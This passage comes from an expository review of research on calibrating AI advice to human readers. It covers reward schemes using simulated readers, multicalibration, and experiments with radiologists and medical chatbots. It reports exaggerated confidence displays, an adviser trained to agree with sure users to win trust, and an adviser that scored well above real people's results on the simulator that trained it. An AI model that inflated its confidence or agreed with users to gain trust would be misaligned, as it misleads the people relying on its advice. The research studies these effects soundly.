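However, the text need not be literally true. Vodrahalli and colleagues also used a logarithmic penalty on people's final responses, and ended up with an exaggerated display. Suppose a claim is 70% likely, and a reader moves only half as far from 50% as the stated probability. If the text gives 70%, the reader believes 60%, and the expected reward is −0.632. If it gives 90%, the reader believes 70%, and the expected reward is −0.611, the highest possible. For a reader who takes numbers at face value, the expected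 reward is −0.611 if the text gives 70% and only −0.765 if it gives 90%.

The reward is for accurate beliefs in the surrogate reader, and the probabilities in the text stay accurate only because the surrogate takes them literally. Real readers will form accurate beliefs only if the surrogate interprets the text as they do. If a developer trains with a surrogate that moves only halfway toward a stated probability, but real users take it literally, they will be 90% sure of something that is 70% likely.

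### Results on quizzes, science and biographies

Band and colleagues compared their model with versions of Llama 2 trained in other ways. The strongest of these was trained using reinforcement learning that rewarded paragraphs containing the right answer. Claude served as the reader in most of the tests. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE).

| Test | Rewarded for correct answers | Summary distillation only | Full method |
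|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 64.1%, 0.36 | 62.5%, 0.16 | 65.7%, 0.09 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
| Biographies | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

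The full method had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in every row, without losing accuracy. But comparing it with the first column exaggerates the improvement, because the competitor's answers never expressed doubt. The evaluators treated them all as 100% confident, so the competitor's ECE is the share it got wrong. Comparing the second and third columns isolates the effect of rewarding the reader's forecast. On TriviaQA, this reward lowered ECE from 0.17 to 0.11 and raised accuracy by nearly four points.

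The skill carried over only partly to unfamiliar subjects. The model had trained on trivia alone, and on biomedical questions the reader's confidence was still off by an average of 34 percentage points. For the biographies, Claude split each one into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Band and colleagues attribute some of the biographies' higher accuracy to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

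A developer can also get similar calibration without this training. When Claude merged eight of Llama 2's paragraphs for each test question, accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.7% and the ECE was 0.11. This method requires writing nine texts for every answer, which the trained model avoids. GPT-4, shown eight examples of merged summaries, reached 80.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.12. Its readers would have been about as well calibrated as the trained model's and right much more often. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also leaves the original model unchanged, but corrects the confidence expressed in a finished answer and has a language model rewrite the wording to match.

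### Readers who ignore what they know

The figures for human readers are close to those for simulated readers, but the people did not form opinions as they ordinarily would. Band and colleagues gave each of them the question, the paragraph and the true answer. The readers reported how much confidence the paragraph expressed in its leading answer, and whether that answer was right. Band and colleagues told them to interpret the text literally and, throughout the evaluation, asked readers to set aside anything they already knew.

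The researchers also selected the readers for this skill. Of 117 crowdworkers who tried one sample question, 32 passed. The 15 who did best on a second, hour-long test went on to the main task, and the researchers later dropped five of them whose judgements had stopped agreeing with Claude's. This selection therefore explains some of the agreement between human and simulated readers.

So the experiment shows that careful people can find a reasonably calibrated probability in the text, but not what someone would believe after reading it for their own purposes. Band and colleagues were interested in users who depend heavily on the model, and for those users the difference may be small. It matters much more for an expert. Suppose a paragraph puts the probability of a diagnosis at 60%, and the doctor has a test result that is three times as likely if the diagnosis is correct than if it is wrong.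 The doctor should move to about 82% if the model hadn't seen the result, but stay at 60% if it had. A reader with no evidence of their own never faces this choice, so the reward can't train the model to help with it.

The training also avoids most of the difficulty of interpreting language. Many of the model's confidence statements are percentages. For biographies, where vaguer phrases were more common, the researchers gave Claude a table from an older study of how people understand such phrases. In the table, "likely" means 75% and "possible" means 30%. The researchers leave for future work the question of how well a model's reading of "fairly sure" matches its users' reading.

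### Rewarding real people's decisions

The most recent successor, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), replaces the literal reader with a model of what people actually decide. Participants judged whether a short social media post was written by a person or by AI. The adviser wrote two to six hints, each beginning with "Look for", and left the verdict to the reader.

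Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with hints from three leading models. They were right 51.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts, for any post and set of hints, what share of people will answer "AI". The simulator was only moderately good at picking which of two sets of hints for the same post led to more accurate answers. Among pairs whose results differed, it scored 64% overall, counting ties as half, and 72% when people's accuracy differed by at least 25 percentage points.

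The reward is the logarithm of the predicted share of people who decide correctly. Shu and colleagues used it to train Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and tested the hints on 1,277 new participants. After adjusting for differences between people and posts, they estimated accuracy at 50.2% without hints and 63.8% with hints from the new method. The best alternative, which used the same procedure with a language model in place of the volunteers, reached 55.2%.

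The next table shows the unadjusted results for the four trained advisers, along with what the simulator predicted for them.

| What the training rewarded | People's accuracy | Simulator's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, predicted from real people's | 63.7% | 71.2% |
| Correct decisions, predicted from a language model's | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.7% | 48.4% |
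| Hints that people preferred | 54.3% | 51.4% |

This is good evidence for the human-centred target. People brought their own knowledge, made real choices, and did better with an adviser trained on such choices than with one trained to be right itself. The gain also appeared in a second task, guessing whether a speech in the US Congress came from a Democrat or a Republican. Accuracy was 50.7% without hints, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model that had seen worked examples, and 61.7% with the new method. In the main experiment, the researchers didn't run all the conditions on the website at the same time, so some of the differences could reflect who was visiting.

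The simulator's estimate was 7.5 points too high for the one adviser trained to do well on it. For the others, its estimates were either right on average or too low. The language model was also a poor substitute for people because it could probably already recognize AI writing. Given the same hints as the volunteers, it was right 76.4% of the time. Training an adviser on its decisions therefore did little to reward explaining what human readers were missing.

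This method looks weakest when compared with the model working alone. The version trained on its own verdicts classified 85.6% of the test posts correctly, so anyone who followed its verdict would have beaten the best-advised participants by more than 20 percentage points. Shu and colleagues withheld the verdict to stop people from deferring to it automatically, but the hints may have partly revealed it. For posts written by AI, 81% of the new method's hints pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method. The experiment doesn't distinguish readers who learned what to look for from readers who guessed which answer the hints favored.

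The logarithm causes a problem here that it doesn't cause for Band and colleagues, because these readers have to choose an answer instead of stating a probability. Suppose the model is 85% sure that a post is AI-written, and its hints lead a share s of readers to answer "AI". The expected reward is

0.85 · ln s + 0.15 · ln(1 − s)

which is highest when s is 85%. Readers would then be right 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of the time. If the hints had convinced everyone, they would have been right 85% of the time. A rule that produces an honest forecast from one reader therefore produces a divided crowd when readers must decide. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that someone should compare their reward with one that uses the predicted accuracy directly. Their participants were far below both figures, so this probably wasn't what held them back.

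*ComplLLM*, from earlier in 2026, also rewards better decisions but assumes an ideal reader. Its model is given an existing recommendation, such as a risk score from an X-ray, and a text such as the radiologist's report. It is rewarded for pointing out findings in the report that would raise the best achievable payoff above what the score alone allows. Findings that aren't in the report earn nothing, and the model gets the full reward for adding nothing when there is nothing useful to add. This approach addresses the case of a doctor who might count the same evidence twice, which can't be represented by a reader who has no evidence. The researchers report that it improved people's decisions in a test on moderating online content. But the reward doesn't account for how people respond, so a finding that users habitually ignore earns as much as one they act on.

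### Rewarding whole conversations

A reader can also ask the model a follow-up question, and what they conclude may depend on whether it asked the right question first. In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), the reward for a reply depends on where the conversation goes next. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The developer then scores the whole exchange:

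score = task success − length penalty + engagement

A reply's reward is its average score over several simulated continuations of the conversation. The score combines task success, such as whether the final code passes its tests, with a penalty that grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, and an engagement rating from 0 to 1 given by another language model. A clarifying question doesn't immediately solve the task, but it can receive a high reward if it prevents a wrong program two turns later.

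Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way. With simulated users, it solved 16.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when told to ask questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16%. It also answered clear questions directly 72% of the time, down from 90%.

The researchers then had 201 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the new model than with the original, and people finished in 10.4% less time. But these tasks had no right answer, so the study can't show that anyone drew better conclusions.

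Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much such training depends on the simulated user in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant and changed only the simulator. Language models scored each conversation, and 283 people later compared the resulting assistants. When the simulator was a language model told to act like a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, not a detectable gain. They preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time when the simulator had been trained on messages from real users. On a separate benchmark, the second assistant's advantage was largest in creative writing and not statistically significant in mathematics or coding. So the better simulator seems to have improved how the assistant dealt with people more than its ability to find correct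 answers.

### Rewarding acceptance of the right answers

The simplest human response to reward is whether the person accepts an answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models with a simulated listener that accepts or rejects answers to trivia questions. The method ranks the possible results:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
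3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

For each question, the model writes ten responses, and training favours those with better results. The listener is also a language model and may be able to answer the question without help, so the researchers delete the answer from the response before the listener sees it. The listener must judge by how the response sounds, including its tone and any supporting detail. The method therefore covers confidence expressed without numbers, such as when a model invents a memory of having seen a film in the cinema. Band and colleagues mostly avoid such forms of confidence by using percentages.

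The human test was small, with five annotators and 100 questions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues left out the questions whose answers the annotators already knew.

| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| All responses judged | 79 | 78 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers from the trained model as from the original, and almost as many right ones. If the remaining responses count as correct rejections, their decisions were right 52% of the time with the original model and 69% with the trained one. The trained model's answers were no more accurate, so the improvement came from how it expressed them. Five annotators are too few to represent users in general, but training the model on a simulated listener did improve these annotators' judgement.

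The training also taught the model to abstain, although none of the training examples contained an abstention. The share of questions that Mistral 7B left unanswered rose from 1% to 25%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Training the same model only to prefer correct answers raised truthfulness to 0.39.

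The ranking treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one, which suits a patient checking a drug dose but not someone brainstorming names for a character. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting the ranking to the setting. The listener also rewarded a tone that people might not enjoy. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason for answering December with 100% confidence.

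## Fitting truthful confidence to the person who uses it

The same cases can have more than one set of calibrated probabilities. In the frost example, the 30% forecast and the more detailed forecasts based on cloud cover were both calibrated. A developer can therefore show only calibrated numbers and still choose the ones that suit a particular user. This approach falls between showing everyone the model's own confidence and exaggerating that confidence until people respond well, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did.

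### When calibrated confidence defeats a sensible user

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study someone who must decide yes or no, already has an opinion, and then sees the AI's probability that "yes" is right. They assume that a sensible person's decisions are monotone, meaning that a higher probability from the AI, or more confidence in "yes" from the person, can change a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. A doctor who treats a patient when both the doctor and the AI put the chance of benefit at 70% should also treat when both put it at 80%.

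They then prove that calibration can make every monotone policy worse than the best policy. Suppose the four combinations in this table are equally common.

| AI's probability of "yes" | User's confidence in "yes" | True chance of "yes" | Best decision | Best monotone decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low | 0.1 | No | No |
| 0.4 | High | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | Low | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | High | 0.4 | No | Yes |

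The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 0.1 and 0.7 average 0.4, and 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.6. The user's confidence is informative too, since "yes" is right 45% of the time when it is low and 55% when it is high. The best policy is right (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 75% of the time, but it requires the user to decide "no" when the user's confidence and the AI's number are both at their highest. A monotone user who decides "yes" in the second row must also decide "yes" in the fourth, where the AI's number is higher. The best monotone policy is right (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.4)/4 = 70% of the time.

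Something like this could happen if harmless scars looked like tumours to both a doctor and an AI, while real tumours usually alarmed only one of them. A scan that alarmed both would then be less worrying than a scan that alarmed only one. The doctor could in principle learn this, but few people would think to look for such a rule.

A more accurate model of the usual kind doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even if the AI gives the exact probability implied by everything it can observe. The user also knows things that the AI doesn't, so the AI's probability is an average over cases that the user could tell apart.

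### Human alignment and multicalibration

The remedy is to make the two kinds of confidence point in the same direction. Let P(h, b) be the frequency of "yes" among cases where the user's own confidence is h and the AI's is b. The AI is perfectly aligned with the user if

P(h, b) ≤ P(h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

It is α-aligned if no such pair breaks the rule by more than α, after setting aside at most a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of user confidence. The worst violation in the table is 0.4, which is the drop from the third row to the fourth.

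If the AI is α-aligned, some monotone policy comes close to the best possible one. Writing u(decision, truth) for the value of each result, its expected value falls short by at most

α · [u(yes, yes) − u(no, yes) + 1.5 · (u(no, no) − u(yes, no))]

If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the bracket equals 2.5. A monotone user then loses at most five percentage points of accuracy with an AI whose α is 0.02, and none with a perfectly aligned AI. The limit is loose for larger violations. At α = 0.4 it allows a loss of 100 points, while the actual loss in the example is five. It also guarantees only that a good monotone policy exists, so users still have to find it.

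Alignment depends only on the order of the AI's numbers, so it doesn't make them true. The formula that Vodrahalli and colleagues used to exaggerate confidence would leave an aligned AI aligned, as long as it kept different numbers distinct. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore ask for calibration as well, and they get both properties from multicalibration. In fairness research, where the idea comes from, this means that a model's probabilities are calibrated within each of many groups of people as well as overall. Here, cases are grouped by the user's own confidence.

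To see why this works, suppose that, at each level of user confidence, every displayed number is within α/2 of the true frequency. Then if one case has a lower displayed number than another, its true frequency can be higher by at most α.

In practice, users state their confidence before they see the AI's. The developer sorts past cases by the user's confidence, then divides each level into equal-sized groups by the AI's original confidence. For a new case, the user sees how often the answer was "yes" in the matching group. In the example, a user with low confidence sees 10% instead of 40% and 80% instead of 60%. A user with high confidence sees 70% instead of 40% and 40% instead of 60%. The best policy is now to decide "yes" when the displayed number is above 50%, and it is right 75% of the time.

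With a fixed number of groups, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many past cases. Levels of confidence that users rarely report also increase the number of cases needed, because each level must have enough of its own.

The old and new displays both have zero calibration error, but the new one lowers the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.175. The whole improvement is in resolution and comes from what the user knows. The original AI is right 60% of the time when it decides alone, while anyone who follows the new display is right 75% of the time. The method is therefore closer to combining two judgements by formula than to ordinary advice. A user who doesn't realize this may count their own opinion twice. If a confident user sees 40% and raises it to 55% because they were already confident, they make the mistake the display was meant to prevent.

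### Evidence from people

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for misalignment in the painting, city, sarcasm and income data that Vodrahalli's group had collected. They used 15,063 answers from 471 Americans. The higher the AI's number was, the further people moved towards "yes", whatever they had first thought. This supports the assumption that people are monotone on average.

The researchers measured misalignment by comparing pairs of groups in which the first group was at least as high as the second in both kinds of confidence. The expected alignment error is the average amount by which "yes" was less frequent in the first group when it should have been at least as frequent, counting zero for pairs that followed this rule. It was 0.00006 for cities, 0.00045 for paintings, 0.0038 for sarcasm and 0.009 for income. Calibration hardly reflected these differences. The ECE was 0.084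 for paintings and 0.109 for income, although income's alignment error was 20 times as large.

People with advice outperformed the AI alone only on cities, the best-aligned task, but the results on the other tasks don't follow the order of alignment. On income, the worst-aligned task, people with advice had an area under the ROC curve of 79.9%, and the AI had 80.0%. On paintings, the second-best aligned, people had 82.0% and the AI had 86.7%. The tasks also differed in many ways besides alignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez caution that they hadn't shown that better alignment improves decisions on any one task.

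Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested this with a card game in a second study, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each of 24 rounds, the computer picked a card from a pile of 65. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the picked card, and gave their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their answer. They gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, with a bonus of £0.12 per point. The AI's probability carried about as much information as 13 cards, less than the 21 cards participants saw. But the researchers told participants that the AI had seen every card and might make errors.

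Three groups of about 100 people had the same AI, which was calibrated by design. The researchers varied its alignment by choosing which cards people saw. Suppose the AI shows 60% for two piles, one 70% red and the other 50%. If people see too few red cards from the first pile and too many from the second, their confidence will be lower for the pile with more red. The researchers produced the least aligned group this way, by biasing the cards towards the AI's number. A fourth group saw cards with the same bias, but its AI was multicalibrated using games played by 302 other people.

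| Cards shown to participants | ECE | Expected alignment error | Largest alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.055 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the AI's number | 0.090 | 0.0007 | 0.10 |
| Biased towards the AI's number | 0.036 | 0.0069 | 0.20 |
| Biased towards it, multicalibrated AI | 0.033 | 0.0024 | 0.12 |

Among the three groups with the original AI, the least aligned group had the lowest measured expected calibration error (ECE). But when people's first guess went against the majority colour of the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups corrected it more often, by at least 15 percentage points. When their first guess was the better one, they kept it less often, by one or two points. A developer who checked only the ECE would have expected the least aligned group to do best.

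The groups saw different cards but had the same AI, so the 15-point difference doesn't cleanly measure what a developer could gain. Cards biased towards the AI's number tend to make people err in the same direction as the AI, so its advice can correct fewer of their mistakes. The multicalibrated AI provides a fairer test. It reduced the expected alignment error by two thirds, but it improved people's choices by only two percentage points, both when their first guess was wrong and when it was right. The evidence of improvement was strong when the first guess was right. When it was wrong, the odds of any improvement were 2.59 to 1, a probability of about 72%. The researchers expect a larger effect with more data and finer groups.

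The theorem about monotone policies explains little of either result. The researchers calculated the best accuracy a monotone player could reach and found it nearly the same in every group. The groups differed more in how close people came to that accuracy.

### Learning which advice to follow

Alignment might help by making a good policy easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a learner who makes T decisions and finds out the right answer after each. It measures regret, which here means the total value lost compared with using the best policy from the start.

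Without alignment, the learner may need a separate rule for every combination of user and AI confidence. With H levels of user confidence and B levels of AI confidence, the regret of any method can grow at least as fast as √(H · B · T). With perfect alignment, the best policy has one threshold for each level of user confidence, such as "when I doubt it, decide yes only if the AI shows more than 70%". The learner can then use each outcome to work out how well every possible threshold at that level would have done. Regret grows no faster than about √(H · T · log T), however many levels the AI uses.

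Ignoring constants, these formulas give 2,000 and about 600 for 10,000 decisions with four levels of user confidence and 100 levels of AI confidence. With only ten levels of AI confidence, they give about 630 and 600. Alignment therefore seems to help most when the AI shows many levels of confidence.

The researchers ran both kinds of learner on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. The learner that looked for thresholds had less regret in every card-game group and on every task except income. Alignment was imperfect in all of them, but the method requires only that "yes" becomes more frequent as the AI's number rises at each level of user confidence. The income data did not meet even this weaker condition.

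These learners were computer programs, so the results show how hard the problem is, not how people solve it. The results also depend on the learner seeing the outcome whatever the decision. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave such cases for future work.

### When the user's confidence changes

Multicalibration treats the user's confidence as a stable measurement, but the AI can change it. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes in three stages of 40 tasks each, first alone, then with an AI, and then alone again. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and some of this shift remained after the AI was gone. The effect was smaller when people learned immediately whether they had been right.

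Such a shift can make a display false without any change to the model. In the four-row example, suppose that working with a confident AI leads users to report high confidence in half of the cases where they would once have reported low. The display still shows 70% or 40% to users who report high confidence. But many of these cases would once have been reported as low confidence, so the true frequencies are now 50% where the display shows 70%, and 53% where it shows 40%. Someone who follows the display is right only 57.5% of the time, down from 75% and below the 60% they would get by following the original AI.

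The original AI stays calibrated after this change, because its numbers never depended on what users reported. Refitting the display would make it truthful again, but accuracy could still reach only 60%, because the users' reports have become less informative. A developer who fits confidence to users therefore has to keep checking the fit, and may need to give users feedback so that their own judgements stay useful.

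### Agreeing with users to win their trust

People may decide how far to trust an adviser by whether it agrees with them, as well as by the confidence it displays. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people had no information about a model's performance, how often it agreed with them when they felt confident influenced how much they relied on it. This influence changed once they learned how well the model performed overall.

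*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* turns this tendency into a model of the user. When users are sure, they decide alone. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with probability

r = 1 − (the AI's rate of disagreement with them when they are sure)

Suppose a user is sure in half of all cases, and is right in 80% of those cases and 50% of the others. An adviser that is always right when the user is sure must contradict them in 20% of those cases, so they follow its advice only 80% of the time when they are unsure. The table compares this adviser with a more agreeable one and with one that agrees when the user is sure but keeps its full accuracy otherwise.

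| Adviser | Right when user is sure | Right when user is unsure | Adviser's accuracy | User follows it when unsure | User's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100% | 90% | 95% | 80% | 81% |
| Agreeable | 80% | 85% | 82.5% | 100% | 82.5% |
| Switching | 80% | 90% | 85% | 100% | 85% |

The user does better with the agreeable adviser than with the accurate one, even though the agreeable one is right much less often. The researchers argue that a single model can't be the best at both winning trust and correcting errors. They prove, for logistic regression, that when the two aims conflict, the model loses more accuracy on unsure cases for each further gain in agreement as it approaches the most agreeable model. Part of this effect would occur near any optimum, because there is hardly any agreement left to gain. A large enough single model could also learn to behave differently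 on the two kinds of case, since two models and a switch amount to one larger model.

Their remedy is to train one model to agree with users where they are sure and another to be right where they are unsure. For each case, the user sees advice from whichever model is more confident, so nobody has to ask how sure the user is. If p is the share of cases where users are sure and a is their accuracy there, two models reduce the loss, compared with the best single model, by at least

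(2a − 1) · μ · p(1 − p) · D²/2

Here D is the distance between the two models' parameters, and μ measures how quickly the loss rises away from each optimum. The benefit is therefore greatest when both kinds of case are common and need very different models. A simulation of college admissions followed this pattern, but the switch was given each applicant's group and the single models weren't.

The researchers then used photographs of everyday objects, which people recognize easily, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. They simulated users from 4,644 human answers about 500 images. They stopped training each model when it was about as accurate as a person, so that people could still contribute.

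| Adviser | AI alone | Simulated user with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree when users are sure | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained for cases where users are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained on the final decision | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, switched by their own confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper reports relative gains of up to 9% over the standard AI and 6% over the one trained on the final decision, equal to 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points. These gains may have little to do with trust, because the two models together were also nearly 13 points more accurate than the standard AI, and the researchers didn't test a single model with that accuracy. The combined system would also have been right 7.5 points more often without the user. No real person took part in the comparison, so it doesn't test whether agreement wins trust in the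 way the formula assumes.

A multicalibrated display of 40% is truthful about similar cases, even if the user would prefer a higher number. A model trained to agree predicts what the user will think. In the paper's guarantee for the switch, this model's confidence estimates the chance that it matches the user, so it would be false to display that number as the chance of being right. Its recommendation also fails Murphy's test of consistency whenever the developer has a better estimate but shows the agreeable one.

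This does no harm in the model in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, which assumes that users who are sure always decide alone. The agreeing advice therefore builds trust without changing any decision. A real doctor might treat the agreement as a second opinion and cancel a further test. In the invented example, the switching adviser would confirm the user's mistake in one of every five cases where the user is sure. The paper also warns that AI designed to agree with people can reinforce their wrong intuitions.

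Trust won in this way may also be undeserved. The formula for r ignores how accurate the AI is when the user is unsure, so users would still follow an agreeable adviser every time they were unsure, even if it were right in only 40% of those cases. Their accuracy in those cases would then fall from 50% to 40%. It is more honest to win trust by showing users how often the adviser has been right when people like them were unsure. A user who knew that the accurate adviser was right in 90% of those cases could follow it every time and reach 85% overall, as with the switching adviser. If they also accepted its corrections when they felt sure, they would reach 95%.

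## Whether better advice leads to better decisions

The case for accuracy assumes that people decide better when their adviser is right more often, and the case for calibration assumes that they make good use of a calibrated probability. Researchers have tested both assumptions on crowdworkers, radiologists, recruiters and members of the public. AI advice usually helps people, but when the AI is better than they are, they usually do worse than if they had copied it.

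### Better than working alone, worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

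| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
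| The same, when creating text or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The first row supports the case for accuracy, because people clearly did better with the advice than alone. When the AI was better than the people working alone, their gain was even larger, at 0.74. But they also rejected enough good advice, or accepted enough bad advice, to perform well below the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one research team. Both used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. If they had chosen at random between their own answers and the AI's, they would have averaged between 73% and 81% on the birds, so they must have been good at telling which answer to trust. Their 69% accuracy doesn't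 show that they had this skill with the reviews, because they could have reached it by following the AI on a random three quarters or so of the questions. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to override the AI.

These averages hide large differences between experiments. They also compare different tasks and different AIs, so they can't show what happens when a developer improves the AI that a particular group uses.

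### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2023, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and gave a probability for each possible condition. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray. In one version of the experiment, each radiologist read the same patients' X-rays under all four combinations, at least two weeks apart to let memories fade. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced specialists.

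The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) later reanalyzed the same experiment, converting the probabilities into yes-or-no answers on 15 findings. The radiologists agreed with the specialists 90.09% of the time without the AI and 90.61% with it.

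The radiologists' probabilities moved towards the AI's, so they had taken the advice into account. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and, as Moehring described, counted the evidence in the X-ray twice.

The effect of each mistake is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Bayes' law says that

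odds after advice = odds before advice × L

where L is how many times more likely the AI's report is if the condition is present than if it is absent, *given what the radiologist has already seen*. Someone who gives the AI too little weight uses L raised to a power below 1. Someone who double-counts uses the value of L that would be right if they had seen nothing.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, so the odds are 1/9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as likely in patients with the condition as in those without it, which raises the odds to 6/9 and the probability to 40%. The AI also reports 40%, based on the same shadow. Its report adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 40%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies the odds by six again and reaches 80%, which would be right only if the AI's report were based on new and equally strong evidence.

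| How the radiologist treats the AI's report | AI saw the same shadow | AI saw something new |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 40% | 80% |
| As new evidence, with full weight | 80% | 80% |
| As new evidence, with half weight (a power of ½) | 62% | 62% |

Giving the advice too little weight, like reacting weakly in Whitmeyer's examples, does no harm by itself. Agarwal and colleagues prove that assistance always improves diagnoses if this is the only mistake. Double-counting can push someone past the right probability. In the second column, it raises the estimate to 62% when the right probability is 40%, so a radiologist who diagnoses the condition above 50% wrongly diagnoses it.

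In this example, the two mistakes partly cancel. Persuading the radiologist to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but move the wrong answer from 62% to 80%. The exaggerated display that helped Vodrahalli's participants could therefore do harm here. Moehring's proposed adviser, which supplies only the information the user lacks, would do better, as would one that shows where its evidence came from.

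The experiment used a 2019 algorithm, and a newer one would probably be right more often. But if it reads the same image, it still shares much of its evidence with the radiologist. According to Agarwal and colleagues, most patients in their data would be best served by a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few by a radiologist who can see the AI's predictions.

### Members of the public and medical chatbots

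Radiologists see the same image as the AI, but a patient has to describe the case to it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that much of the model's knowledge did not reach the person using it. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or their own knowledge.

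The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

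The table shows that accuracy first dropped during the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of them, compared with about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

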